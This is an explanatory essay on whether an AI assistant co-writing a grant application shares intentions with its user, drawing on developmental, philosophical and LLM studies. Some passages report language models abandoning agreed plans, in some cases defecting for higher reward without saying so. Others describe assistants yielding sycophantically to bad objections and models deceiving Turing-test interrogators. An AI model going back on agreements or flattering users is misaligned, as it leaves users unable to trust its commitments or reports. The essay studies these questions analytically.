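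*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports detailed results for a game that fits this description. Each model has projects that the other can't see, such as one that turns three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. The two exchange up to five messages each, then buy from a common pool at the same time. If their combined requests for any resource exceed the pool, neither earns anything. Each game lasts four rounds. The study paired Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash with one another and with copies of themselves in 720 games. It used only scenarios that each model could solve alone when it had all the information.

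The pairs asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 24.7% when their goals conflicted most and 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible. Talking still helped a great deal. When goals conflicted most, pairs of identical models earned 63% of the best possible joint reward with messages and 18% without them. Results from this game bear on each of the three stages:

| Stage | Breakdown reported in *When Plans Collide* | Related result from Yao and colleagues |
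|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Models disclose too little for good planning | A model volunteered information about its projects in 56% of rounds |
| Plan formation | Models settle on uninformed proposals, or don't plan jointly at all | In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20% of explicit proposals exactly |
| Execution | Models abandon plans they have agreed on | An agreement was abandoned in 17% of all rounds, and in 42% of those where the pair asked for too much |

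The failures of execution matter most for commitment. In some cases, the model that had proposed a split worked out a new purchase in its private notes without mentioning its proposal, which looks like forgetting. In others, the partner accepted the plan and the proposer then switched to a purchase that would earn it more, which looks more like going back on its word. Yao and colleagues say they can't yet fully separate breakdowns in understanding from rational defection. They compare the second pattern to a form of sycophancy in which agreeable words help a conversation go smoothly without changing what the speaker does.

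When Qwen and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects from the start, misunderstandings about the partner fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1%, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. A language model labelled the rounds, and in a sample of 40 it agreed only moderately with human labels for some categories, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Penalties did change the models' behaviour. In games where the scenario stayed the same, pairs repeated their purchases after 55% of the rounds in which they had stayed within the supply, but after only 0.6% of the rounds in which they had exceeded it. This is good evidence that models respond to a loss within a game, but much weaker evidence that they accept a rebuke, because a model could avoid scoring zero again without recognising that it had let its partner down.

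Both papers pair models with models, so neither measures how often an assistant abandons an agreement with a person. Failure is also probably more likely in the game than in the grant application. The biologist's assistant has no private project competing with hers, and she can inspect a half-finished budget and object before any harm is done, whereas the models in the game commit to their purchases simultaneously. Yao and colleagues didn't test flagship models or pairs of people, who also break agreements.

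Still, some of these failures could also happen with a human partner. A model that doesn't follow its own proposal when it acts could do the same when it has made the proposal to a person. The biologist therefore has some reason not to rely on the assistant's "agreed", and to ask it to check the budget against the agreement before it moves on to the summary.

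## How is shared intentionality tested in children and apes, and do those tests work on a language model?

An assistant can write "agreed" and then ignore the agreement, so the word is weak evidence of shared intentionality. Infants and apes can't say it at all, so psychologists have designed tests of what they do when something interrupts a joint activity. We can adapt most of these tests to a conversation with an assistant, but the results are harder to interpret.

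### A partner who stops playing

*Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees* (Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, 2006) describes an experiment with 32 children, half aged 18 months and half 24 months. Each child played with an adult on four devices that took two people to operate. In one, a toy sat inside a cylinder that moved up and down. One player had to push the cylinder up and hold it there while the other reached in from the far side, and screens prevented anyone from doing both. In another, the players held opposite sides of a small trampoline and bounced a wooden block on it. After two normal rounds, the adult stopped playing for 15 seconds in the middle of each of the next two. He looked at the child but didn't respond to anything the child did.

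A child who had only learned a useful routine might carry on alone or wander off, but one who had a joint goal with the adult should try to bring him back. Every child did so at least once, for example by pointing at the apparatus, pushing the adult's handle towards him or telling him to "Lift it". On average, the children communicated with him in 60% of interruptions at 18 months and 64% at 24 months, counting even a single gesture. Trying to re-engage him was their main activity in only 22% of interruptions at 18 months and 38% at 24 months. In the rest, they mostly waited, tried to do the task alone or lost interest.

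The experimenters gave similar tasks to three young human-raised chimpanzees, with a familiar caretaker as the partner and food in place of the toys. The chimpanzees never communicated with her in any of the 22 interruptions. In 19 of them, they mostly tried to get the food alone or gave up. They also had no interest in the trampoline. These chimpanzees had asked people for help in other experiments, for instance by handing over containers they couldn't open, so they could make requests. Warneken and colleagues concluded that each chimpanzee had only the individual goal of getting the food. But three animals is a very small sample, and the experimenters couldn't reliably tell where the chimpanzees were looking, so they may have missed subtler attempts to communicate.

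Other results with apes are mixed. In an experiment from the 1990s, one male chimpanzee learned to wait for his partner and sometimes took her arm and led her to the apparatus. Warneken, Gräfenhain and Tomasello (2012), in *Collaborative partner or social tool?*, acknowledged several studies in which primates tried to get a partner to resume a social activity. Heesen and colleagues, who studied bonobos, also dispute the claim that only humans make joint commitments. If other apes do try to bring a partner back, either they share some of the capacity Tomasello considers uniquely human, or an animal can pass this test without it.

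Children might also prod the adult simply because they see her as a tool for getting what they want, and she has stopped working. The 2012 study tested this "social tool" explanation on 24 children aged 27 months, and then on a group aged 21 months. Half of the games didn't need a partner. In one of these, each player rolled a toy train down a separate ramp. The adult also stopped for different reasons. Sometimes she knocked her train off the ramp and said "Oh, whoops!", and sometimes she put it on the floor and said "Well, no".

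The older children encouraged their partner about equally often whether they needed her (34% of interruptions) or not (31%). This is good evidence against the social tool explanation, though a child might just enjoy company. They encouraged her more often when she was unable to continue (39%) than when she was unwilling (26%), and the younger group showed the same pattern. This suggests that children respond to why a partner stopped, not just to the fact that she stopped.

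This is weaker evidence of a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. On Gilbert's theory, the child would have most reason to object when the adult chose to stop, but the children encouraged the adult less in that case. Two-year-olds seem to take account of what a partner intends, without necessarily thinking that the partner owes them anything.

### Staying until the partner is finished

Signs of commitment appear about a year later. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) summarise several findings that collaboration changes how three-year-olds treat a partner, and report no reliable signs that younger children feel such a commitment.

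In *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012) had 48 children, aged two and a half or three and a half, work an apparatus in pairs. One child in each pair got her reward early. Her partner could get his only if she carried on, though she would get no further reward. The older children eagerly carried on, but the younger ones did not. A second study confirmed that the younger children understood how the task worked, so confusion is an unlikely explanation.

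To check whether the older children were just being kind, Hamann and colleagues included a condition in which the children hadn't been collaborating. The children helped less readily in that condition. Kindness may explain some of the help, but it doesn't easily explain the difference. According to the 2012 paper on social tools, chimpanzees in a similar experiment did not keep working for a partner once they had their own reward.

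Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments* (2009), tested whether an agreement to play together changes how children respond when their partner stops. An adult either agreed with a three-year-old to play a game together or just joined in with what the child was already doing, and then stopped playing. The children tried to bring her back, or waited for her, significantly more often when the two had agreed to play. When children of this age have to break off from an agreed activity themselves, they feel a need to acknowledge it, and may even apologise. This is close to what Gilbert says people owe each other when they go for a walk together.

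Role reversal tests whether a child understands her partner's part as well as her own. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *The SocialAI school*, give the example of an adult who tickles a child's arm, after which the child tickles the adult's arm. A child who only copied where the tickling happened would tickle her own arm, so children seem to have learned the tickler's role from being tickled. Tomasello's explanation is that they see the activity on two levels, as something *we* are doing and as separate jobs for you and me.

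### The same tests in a conversation

Each of these tests has a rough equivalent for the biologist and her assistant:

| Test | What happens | What a pass would look like |
|---|---|---|
| The partner stops | The biologist has said she will write the section on earlier results, but starts asking about something else | The assistant answers, then reminds her of the section and what the application still needs from her |
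| Role reversal | She has been checking its drafts, and now asks it to check one of hers | It applies the standards she applied to its drafts, including any she never stated as rules |
| The early reward | The assistant's own job, the budget, is finished, but she can't complete the summary without its help | It keeps helping until she has finished, and does so less readily if the two were not writing together |
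| Taking leave | The software gives the assistant a more urgent job halfway through the timetable | It tells her that it is stopping and what remains to be done, and does so less often if they had only been working in parallel |

Some of these tests are hard to adapt to a language model. A chatbot that runs only when a message arrives can't react to a partner who goes silent, so the biologist would have to change the subject instead, or use an assistant that works alone for hours and can send her a reminder. The early reward is even harder to adapt, because an assistant has no obvious equivalent of a child already having the toy she wanted. Finishing its own job is only a loose substitute.

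Role reversal is probably too easy a test for a model. A child normally takes part in a game from one side at a time, whereas a model learns from written conversations that contain both sides. If it can write like a grant reviewer as well as an applicant, that might only show that it has read the work of both. A more informative test is whether the assistant has picked up a standard peculiar to its user. For example, she might cut every sentence in its drafts that promised a "breakthrough" without explaining why, and then deliberately put one in her own draft to see whether the assistant objects.

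The comparisons in these experiments matter more than any single response. A condition without collaboration, like Hamann and colleagues', is even more important for testing assistants, because developers train them to be helpful and polite to everybody. Suppose the biologist is writing one application while the assistant drafts an unrelated one for her colleague. If the assistant reminds her of her missing section as often as when they write together, the reminder is evidence of a helpful disposition, but not of a joint goal.

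We could also copy the comparison between an unable and an unwilling partner. In one conversation, the biologist writes that she can't reach her old data because the server is down, and in another that she doesn't feel like doing that section. An assistant with a joint goal should look for a way around the first problem, and ask in the second case whether she still wants to apply. But any competent reader can tell from her words that the situations differ, whereas the toddlers had to work it out from whether a train fell by accident or the adult put it down.

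### An early test for artificial agents

Kovač and colleagues built the SocialAI School to bring this kind of research to AI. The program generates simple two-dimensional worlds in which an artificial agent has to interact with another character. They based its scenarios on experiments with children and organised them around skills that Tomasello regards as central, including working out what others see, attending jointly, understanding pointing and language, and learning by imitation and role reversal. Researchers can vary the scenarios, and a language model can take part through a text version.

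Kovač and colleagues tested whether agents that had learned to interpret a pointing gesture could do so in new contexts. They also recreated a role-reversal study to find out how much an agent learns about its partner's job by doing its own. Most of these agents used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, but the researchers also included a case study with language models.

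The SocialAI School is more useful for identifying an agent's social skills than for establishing whether it shares a goal with anyone. Kovač and colleagues present it as a first step and don't claim it is enough to produce a socially competent agent. They also accept that an artificial system might not need all the abilities humans use. People play Pictionary, a game of guessing what someone is drawing, partly by reasoning about what the other person wants them to think. If a machine played well without reasoning like this, its success would be evidence that it can coordinate with us, but much weaker evidence that it does so by forming a "we".

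### Why a pass means less for a model

Each child in the 2006 experiment had watched two adults use the apparatus before trying it, so she may have just been copying their movements. Warneken and his colleagues argued that imitation couldn't explain what she did when her partner stopped, because the demonstration contained no interruption for her to copy.

This reply is convincing for toddlers but fails for language models. Their training text is full of people asking whether someone is still there, reminding each other of promises and apologising for having to go. It may well include papers about these experiments. Developers then train assistants to be polite and to follow things up. A model could therefore produce the behaviour we are looking for whether or not it has the capacity that produces it in children. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem,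 though it can arise without the model trying to fool anyone.

The problem is easier to see with made-up numbers. Suppose toddlers with a joint goal try to bring a partner back 80% of the time, and toddlers without one do so 20% of the time. Seeing one attempt should then multiply our odds that the child has a joint goal by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Now suppose training has made reminders so habitual that an assistant sends one 95% of the time if it has a joint goal and 90% of the time if it doesn't. A reminder then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the same behaviour is almost no evidence of a joint goal.

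A failed test can also mislead us. If the assistant never mentions the missing section, it may have no joint goal, or its developers may have discouraged it from nagging. If it stays silent when the biologist abandons the application, it may be respecting her right to do so. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know what the assistant does when she has asked it to hold her to the plan.

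Novel tasks are one remedy. The 2006 experiment used unfamiliar apparatus partly because earlier researchers had interrupted mostly familiar games, so a baby's noises might only have expressed frustration at losing a routine. A new task isn't enough for a model, though, because the model can apply an old habit, such as reminding a silent partner, to any task. A better test would make that habit a mistake. For example, the biologist and the assistant might agree that whenever she changes the subject, her part is finished and the assistant should go on to the next step. An assistant that takes their agreement into account would go on, while one that is only repeating a common pattern would ask about her part. Passing this test would rule out that habit as the explanation, but an assistant could still pass just by following the instruction.

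Another remedy is to measure something that people rarely write about. In *What's Yours Is Mine*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of adults search the same grids of pictures, one looking for animals and the other for plants. A round succeeded only if both answered correctly. Each person then took an unexpected memory test. People recognised their partner's targets better than pictures that neither had been looking for, and a further experiment found the same advantage three days later. Nobody had asked them to remember their partner's pictures, so politeness can't explain the result.

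Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the pairs represented the task as something "we" were doing. That may be too strong, because earlier experiments had found a similar effect when two people sat side by side and took turns at separate tasks. A neighbour's task may be memorable even without a joint goal. The test would also need changing for an assistant, which can reread everything in its context window. When the assistant has to summarise a long conversation to save space, we could check whether it preserves details that matter only to the biologist's part of the application. We would then compare this with a summary from a conversation in which she was working on something else.

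Researchers could also look inside the model, as they did with the planned rhyme, to see whether a representation of the biologist's part of the work produces the reminder. This is probably the most direct remedy, because two models could send the same reminder for different reasons.

A more drastic option is to train a model on text that doesn't contain the behaviour. Removing research papers about toddlers and trampolines would be fairly easy, but removing every exchange in which one person waits for another would be much harder and would take out many novels, film scripts and emails. A model trained on what was left might fail because it was bad at conversation. It seems more practical to remove only the passages in which people excuse themselves before leaving. Developers could then check whether the model still excuses itself when it has agreed to work with someone. If it did, and did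 so less often when there was no agreement, that would be quite good evidence that it had learned something about joint activity from the rest of its training. But this would be evidence about that model, not about the biologist's assistant, whose training text included those passages.

The reinforcement-learning agents in the SocialAI School avoid the problem of imitated text because they learn from rewards in a simulated world. But a similar objection applies to them. If an agent gets a reward whenever it brings its partner back, the reward already explains why it does so.

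### Saying "we" and feeling understood

The assistant's use of "we" is weak evidence of shared intentionality, even though it looks like a direct report of it. People use "we" constantly when they write together, so the gaming problem is at its worst here. The company could also add or remove the word with one line in the system prompt. If the assistant did exactly the same work after being told never to say "we", it would be hard to maintain that the word had been evidence of a joint goal.

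We could still learn something from when the assistant says "we". Three-year-olds treat a game they have agreed to play with an adult differently from one the adult joined without any agreement. Likewise, the assistant might say "we" about the application it is writing with the biologist but "you" about the one she is writing alone, and keep to this even when she carelessly mixes the two up. It should also be able to work out who in the "we" has to act, for example that "we still need the earlier results" means she has to write them. These distinctions would be better evidence than the pronoun alone, though a good mimic of human writing would get many of them right too.

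After two weeks of work, the biologist might sincerely say that the assistant understands what she is trying to do. Her feeling is mainly evidence about her, though it may seem more trustworthy than a model's report because nobody trained her to say so, at least not in the way developers train a model. An assistant can easily encourage this feeling by acknowledging everything she writes.

In the 2006 study with toddlers, the adult was following a script, and a colleague with a stopwatch told him when to start playing again. A child who pointed at the apparatus and looked at him showed that she treated him as a partner, but her behaviour was no evidence of what he intended. She would presumably have behaved the same way whether he was really playing or only doing his job. A user who feels that she and her assistant are partners could be in the same position as the child.

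Her sense of being understood would be better evidence of common ground if it were accurate in detail. To check this, she could write down what she expects the assistant to take for granted about the deadline, the reviewers and the purpose of the second aim, then give it tasks that depend on each assumption. If she felt understood mainly where the assistant relied on the right assumption, her feeling would reflect real common ground. If she felt just as understood where it relied on a wrong one, the feeling probably came from the assistant's manner.

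## Why might mutual constraint be a better test than human-like output?

An assistant can make a user feel understood just by writing the way an understanding person would, so how closely its words resemble a person's may be a poor guide to whether the two are partners. Another approach is to look for mutual constraint, meaning that each party's contributions limit and redirect what the other does next. If the biologist points out that the funder won't pay her salary, the assistant should rework the budget. If the assistant points out that her sampling sites will be under snow in February, she should rework the timetable.

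The case for preferring mutual constraint has no single author, since its parts come from philosophy, psychology and research on dialogue. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Sharing an intention is a relation between two parties. Whether it holds depends on both of them and on how they are connected.
2. Output similarity is a property of one party's words, which we measure by comparing them with what a person would have said.
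3. One party's words could therefore be perfectly human when the relation is absent. If you play a recording of someone's half of a phone call, it sounds just as human with nobody on the other end.
4. The relation could also hold between parties who are very unlike each other. A Martian who communicated in flashes of coloured light could presumably help you carry a piano upstairs.
5. A test for sharing should therefore look at how the parties affect each other, and not at how human one of them sounds.

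Searle would accept only part of step 1, because he thinks a deceived brain in a vat could have a we-intention without a partner. But he requires a real partner for joint action, and he doesn't make sounding human a condition of we-intentions or joint action. Steps 3 and 4 imply that output similarity is neither sufficient nor necessary for sharing, but it could still be useful evidence. The argument also doesn't yet give us a reason to choose mutual constraint over any other relation between two parties, such as one being taller than the other.

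Bratman requires people who act together to respond to each other's intentions and actions as they go along, so two parties who would never do this fail one of his conditions, however well they write.

### Passing for human

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether machines could pass for human in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used his original design, in which an interrogator texts with a person and a machine at the same time, then picks which is the person. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. According to Particle News' *Study finds GPT‑4.5 can be mistaken for a human*, interrogators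 also picked the newer GPT-5 59.3% of the time in a version with fifteen-minute conversations.

A description of a character raised the rate at which people took the same model for a human from 36% to 73%, but it would be strange if it had also doubled the model's capacity to share a goal with them. Interrogators most often cited linguistic style, such as a typo, as the reason for their choices. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The test also gave the model and the interrogator opposing goals, since the model's task was to deceive the interrogator.

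A defender of output similarity could fairly argue that the two properties are related. To pass for human in every possible conversation, a machine would have to respond to objections and corrections as a person does, so it would be constrained as a person is. On this argument, though, similarity is a good test only because it includes responsiveness, and a real test samples very few of the possible conversations. The five-minute games had a median length of eight messages, and in 61% of them the interrogator made small talk, which gives a machine no plan to change.

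Simulated telephone calls separate human-like output from mutual constraint more clearly. Tantucci and Sparvoli (2025), in *AI, be less ‘stereotypical’*, gave ChatGPT the demographic details of Chinese family members and some context, asked it to reproduce their telephone calls, and compared the results with recordings of real ones. When ChatGPT writes both sides of a call between a mother and her son, no mother is waiting for his answer, so even a flawless script would lack the mutual constraint between real speakers.

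Tantucci and Sparvoli found that ChatGPT's scripts simulated engagement between the speakers, and even exaggerated it, but used a narrower vocabulary and more repetitive kinds of request. The scripts also lacked "conversational uniqueness", the unconventional ways of interacting that make one conversation different from another. Real callers may produce these because each has to deal with unexpected things the other says. But a model could also miss them just because it tends to use common phrases, so the result doesn't show that mutual constraint produces them. The scripts still fell short of the possibility described in step 3.

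### Complementing a partner instead of copying her

In 2004 the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed that dialogue works through interactive alignment. Hearing a word or grammatical construction makes a speaker more likely to use it, so partners gradually come to talk alike, which helps them think of the situation alike. Alignment is a likeness between the two partners, whereas output similarity is between a model and people in general, and a model could have either without the other. But both ideas lead us to look for sameness when judging whether a conversation is going well.

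Riccardo Fusaroli, Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi and Kristian Tylén challenged the alignment model in *Dialog as interpersonal synergy* (2013). A synergy is a set of parts that constrain one another so that they work as a unit. If two people are carrying a wardrobe and one lifts her end too high, the other can keep it level by raising his. In conversation, someone who is asked a question should usually answer it rather than repeat it. On this view, good partners often do different things that fit together.

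Rączaszek-Leonardi, Dębska and Sochanowicz (2014), in *Pooling the ground*, describe language as a system of constraints on what people do together, and object to theories in which conversation succeeds when speakers understand the situation in the same way. They argue that partners also need information that only one of them has, and that these differences are why people interact. The biologist knows her fungi and the assistant can search the funder's rules. Finishing the application with quite different knowledge of it wouldn't be a failure if each had used what the other knew where it mattered.

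Fusaroli and Tylén (2015), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, compared the two theories using recordings of 16 pairs of Danish speakers. Each pair saw two brief displays of six striped patches and decided which one contained a patch with stronger contrast. The partners answered separately and, if their answers differed, talked until they agreed. The researchers measured how much better each pair did than its more perceptive member, and tried to predict this from patterns in the pair's speech.

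To measure alignment, they looked for patterns in one partner's speech that recurred in the other's. To measure synergy, they treated the whole conversation as one text, without distinguishing the speakers, and looked for patterns that recurred anywhere in it. They also measured how consistent an individual was, to check that the patterns between people added something. The figures below are the approximate share of the differences in performance that each measure explained, after a standard adjustment for the number of predictors:

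| Feature of speech | Alignment | Synergy | One speaker's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | 25% | 45% | 1% |
| Intonation | 31% | 31% | None |
| Rhythm of speech and pauses | None | 31% | None |

When Fusaroli and Tylén compared the measures, adding alignment did not improve on the predictions from synergy. This is some evidence that successful pairs do more than copy each other, but the study had only 16 pairs and the results are correlations. The synergy measure also counts every repetition, including those where one partner echoes the other, so it doesn't isolate complementary contributions. And the study doesn't show that copying is useless. Fusaroli and Tylén note that settling on one way of expressing confidence helps, because it is hard to tell who is more confident if one partner says "I am almost sure" and the other says "I think".

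Language models can match a conversation partner too closely. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) had four models generate telephone conversations on the same topics as real calls between American strangers, with each model writing both sides. The simulated speakers matched each other's words, grammar and meaning more than the real ones did, and increasingly so as the conversation continued. They also often misused "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh", which people use to coordinate with each other. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. Still, a user could easily be wrong to take an assistant's growing habit of echoing her phrases as a sign of partnership.

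### An interaction that neither party controls

The philosophers Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo gave interaction an even larger role in their 2007 paper on participatory sense-making. They argued that people make sense of a situation partly by coordinating with each other, not only by interpreting it separately. On their definition, two parties interact socially when they regulate how they affect each other, the encounter takes on an organisation of its own, and neither party loses its autonomy.

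One example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step to the other, and this may happen several times. Each step constrains the other person's next one, so the encounter continues although both people are trying to end it. We would miss this if we examined each person's movements separately. But the example is also a reason to be cautious about the mutual-constraint test, because the two people constrain each other effectively without any intention to continue the encounter.

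The autonomy condition makes the theory harder to apply to an assistant. De Jaegher and Di Paolo consider a system autonomous if it maintains itself, as living things do. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models meet this standard. If they are right, the biologist and her assistant could constrain each other throughout the two weeks without taking part in social interaction in De Jaegher and Di Paolo's sense.

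Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for wanting conversation partners to constrain each other. In *Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments as a Path to Better Learning*, they argue that models would learn to reason better from conversations in which a partner disagrees, repairs misunderstandings and asks for reasons. They warn that a model surrounded by agreement will be a poor critic of its own reasoning, but acknowledge that models debating one another can also fall into groupthink and accept a confidently stated mistake.

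This is a proposal about training, not a theory of shared intention. But groupthink is also a problem for the mutual-constraint test, because the models in such a debate change one another's answers without good reasons.

### Recordings and moving copies

Psychologists have used recordings to try to separate a partner's behaviour from her responsiveness. In 1985 Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen reported an experiment in which babies about two months old and their mothers saw each other over a live video link. The researchers then showed the babies a recording of their mothers from earlier in the session. Each mother smiled and talked as she had before, but no longer in response to her baby. The babies looked away more and seemed puzzled or distressed.

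If this result is right, even very young infants respond to the relation and not just to human-like behaviour. But babies tend to get fussier as a session goes on, which could explain a change late in the session. In 1998, Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian reported no reliable difference between two-month-olds' reactions to live and recorded mothers. A year later, Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues reported a study that switched from live video to a recording and back without a break. The babies looked and smiled less during the recording and recovered when the live video returned, which growing fussiness wouldn't explain. These studies were small, so it is still uncertain how early infants become sensitive to this difference.

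An assistant's replies depend on what the user has just written, so it would easily pass a test that only distinguished it from a recording. In a more informative test, experimenters could replace the biologist's messages halfway through the application with ones she had written to a different assistant about the same project. The messages would still sound like her, but they wouldn't answer this assistant's questions or take up its suggestions. An assistant that was relying on her contributions should point out that something has gone wrong, while one that was only producing a suitable reply to each message would probably carry on.

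Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart (2009) created an even purer case with adults. Two blindfolded people in separate rooms each used a computer mouse to move along the same invisible line. A person felt a tap on the finger whenever she met something, and had to click when she thought she had met her partner. She could meet her partner, a stationary object, or a decoy that copied her partner's movements exactly but stayed a fixed distance away. The decoy moved just like a person, but her partner felt nothing when she touched it.

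About 66% of clicks were on the partner, 23% on the decoy and 11% on the stationary object. People were no less likely to click after touching the decoy than after touching the partner, so these figures don't show that they could recognise a responsive partner. People clicked on their partners more because they met them more often. When two people touched, both felt it and turned back to investigate, so they met again. When someone touched the decoy, her partner felt nothing and moved on, and the decoy moved with him.

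This partly supports the argument. The partner and the decoy made the same movements, but only contact with the partner affected both parties. An observer could see this difference in a record of the pair, though the participants often could not tell partner from decoy. But shared intentionality requires each party to be aware of what they share, and mutual constraint let the participants solve their problem without that awareness.

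### A worked measure of influence

To use mutual constraint as a test, we need to measure it. We could record how often a party changes its plan after the other objects, and subtract how often it changes the plan when nobody has objected. We can call the difference the other party's influence on it. We should also distinguish good objections from bad ones. If the biologist objects to the budget by saying the funder doesn't cover overheads, the objection is good if that is true and bad if the funder's rules clearly allow them.

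In this example with invented figures, half of all objections are good, and when no one objects, everyone changes their plans 5% of the time. In pair A, the assistant changes its plan after 95% of the user's good objections and 94% of her bad ones, but the user changes hers after only 6% of the assistant's objections, whether good or bad. In pair B, both parties change their plans after 80% of good objections and 20% of bad ones.

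| | Assistant A | Assistant A's user | Each party in pair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after a good objection | 95% | 6% | 80% |
| Changes after a bad objection | 94% | 6% | 20% |
| Changes after an objection, on average | 94.5% | 6% | 50% |
| Changes without an objection | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Influence of the other party | 89.5 points | 1 point | 45 points |
| Difference between good and bad objections | 1 point | 0 points | 60 points |

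The smaller of the two figures for each pair is a better measure of how *mutual* the constraint is than their sum. Assistant A is constrained by 89.5 points and its user by 1, while each party in pair B is constrained by 45. The sums are almost the same, at 90.5 and 90, even though nearly all of the constraint between assistant A and its user runs one way. Taking the smaller figure gives 1 point for assistant A and its user and 45 for pair B.

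Assistant A also gives way almost as readily when its user is wrong as when she is right, which is an extreme form of sycophancy. She can get it to do what she wants, but she can't use it to find out whether that is a good idea. In pair B, each party is four times as likely to change its plan after a good objection as after a bad one, so a change of plan is at least some evidence that the objection was sound.

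Measuring influence in a real conversation would be harder. The biologist and the assistant might both shorten their sections because the funder has just announced a new page limit, without either influencing the other. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2021), in *Skilled we-intentionality*, emphasise how much of our coordination depends on our surroundings. They describe an experiment in which people lifted planks off a conveyor belt by the ends. As the planks approached the limit of one person's reach, people switched from lifting alone to lifting in pairs. The length of the plank helped organise what the pair did, much as an application form would for two people filling it in.

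An experimenter could rule out a common cause of this kind by choosing at random when one party objects and keeping everything else the same, including the funder's rules. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) builds a similar comparison into its mathematical definition of an agent. Anything can count as a trivial agent under this definition, because we can suppose it is equally satisfied with every outcome. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently under at least two settings of the rest of the system, such as two strategies another agent might adopt. Assistant A would easily meet this condition. It is a useful minimum, but meeting it doesn't show whether an agent responds to good reasons.

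Experimenters would also need to plant objections they knew to be good or bad, since the parties might disagree about which were which. And the measure counts only changes of plan. If the assistant considers a bad objection, checks the rules and explains why the budget should stay as it is, the biologist has influenced what it does next, but her influence isn't counted in the score. An assistant that changed the plan whenever she objected would look more responsive than one that gave her a useful answer.

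### Constraint without partnership

Chess opponents constrain each other very tightly. Every move rules out some of the opponent's plans, and good players respond to real threats and ignore empty ones, so they would do well on both influence and sensitivity to reasons. Kiverstein and Rietveld count playing a game against someone as doing something together, which seems right about the game itself, since both players want a proper game and would object to cheating. But each is trying to defeat the other, so they don't share an aim about who wins.

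Two shops in a price war constrain each other without having a common aim. Each cuts its prices when the other does, for good commercial reasons, though both would rather stop. Mutual constraint without a common aim is therefore not enough for a shared intention. We also need to specify which aim we mean, because the biologist and her assistant might share the aim of finishing the application but not the aim of getting her a permanent job.

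A thermostat and its owner each redirect what the other does, and they might seem to share the goal of a comfortable room. The owner feels cold and turns the dial up, the heating comes on, and she then feels too warm and turns the dial down. But the thermostat would respond the same way if a toddler turned the dial to 30 degrees. Like assistant A, it doesn't distinguish good corrections from bad ones, so we can exclude it by requiring both parties to be sensitive to reasons.

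A thermostat that ignored the toddler would be harder to rule out. But if it did so because its manufacturer had programmed it to reject any setting above 25 degrees, it would also reject a higher setting that the owner had good reason to choose. The best way to find out whether a system responds to reasons, and not just to a feature that usually accompanies them, is to give it good objections of an unfamiliar kind. The biologist could tell the assistant, for example, that a proposed field site is sacred to the people who live nearby, which is a good reason to move the site even though the funder's rules don't mention it.

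Coercion is a harder case. Suppose a robber orders a bank cashier to open the safe. She explains that a time lock will keep it shut for ten minutes, so he decides to empty the tills instead. Few people would call them partners, even though they have influenced each other, both have responded to good reasons, and both want the robbery to end without anyone getting hurt.

The condition Bratman uses to exclude his kidnapper does not as clearly exclude the robber, because the robber works through the cashier's choices. De Jaegher and Di Paolo could say that the robber has taken away too much of the cashier's autonomy for the exchange to count. Gilbert, however, has argued that even a coerced agreement can create a joint commitment. To capture the ordinary idea of a partner, we should probably also require that each party be free to refuse. Assistants refuse some requests, but mainly the kinds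 their developers trained them to refuse.

Constraints can also coordinate things that have no minds. Kiverstein and Rietveld explain synergy using a laser, in which energy constrains photons to behave in a coordinated way, though nobody thinks the photons share an intention. *Human–LLM Asymmetry* (2026), an unsigned blog post, similarly describes conversations with language models as two very different systems whose outputs constrain each other without mutual understanding. The post relies heavily on the claim that the model carries no ongoing interpretation from one turn to the next, which understates what the transcript and stored results allow it to carry forward. But the general point is right, because we can't infer understanding just from each side's output shaping the other's.

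### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence?

These counterexamples show that mutual constraint isn't sufficient for a shared intention. It comes much closer to being sufficient when the parties also have a common end, are sensitive to reasons and are free to refuse, though they may still not be aware that the end is common. Adding these conditions partly returns us to the philosophical theories that the test was supposed to help us apply, since we again have to ask what each party intends. But we can investigate sensitivity to reasons by varying the quality of the objections, and we can look for a common end by observing what both parties do when their original plan fails.

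It is less clear whether mutual constraint is necessary. Two musicians who know a piece perfectly may play it together without either having to correct the other, and they still share an intention. Presumably they share it because each would adjust if the other slowed down or lost her place. If so, we need to know how the biologist and the assistant would respond to problems like these, and we might not learn that from a smooth conversation.

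Searle's business school graduates are a harder case for anyone who thinks such a disposition is necessary. After making their pact, they need never meet again or respond to what the others do. Searle still credits them with a collective intention, whereas Bratman would deny that this is shared cooperative activity. So mutual responsiveness is necessary for shared cooperative activity in Bratman's sense, but not for everything that other philosophers call a collective intention. It seems a reasonable requirement for the grant application, because the parties have to fit their contributions together as they write.

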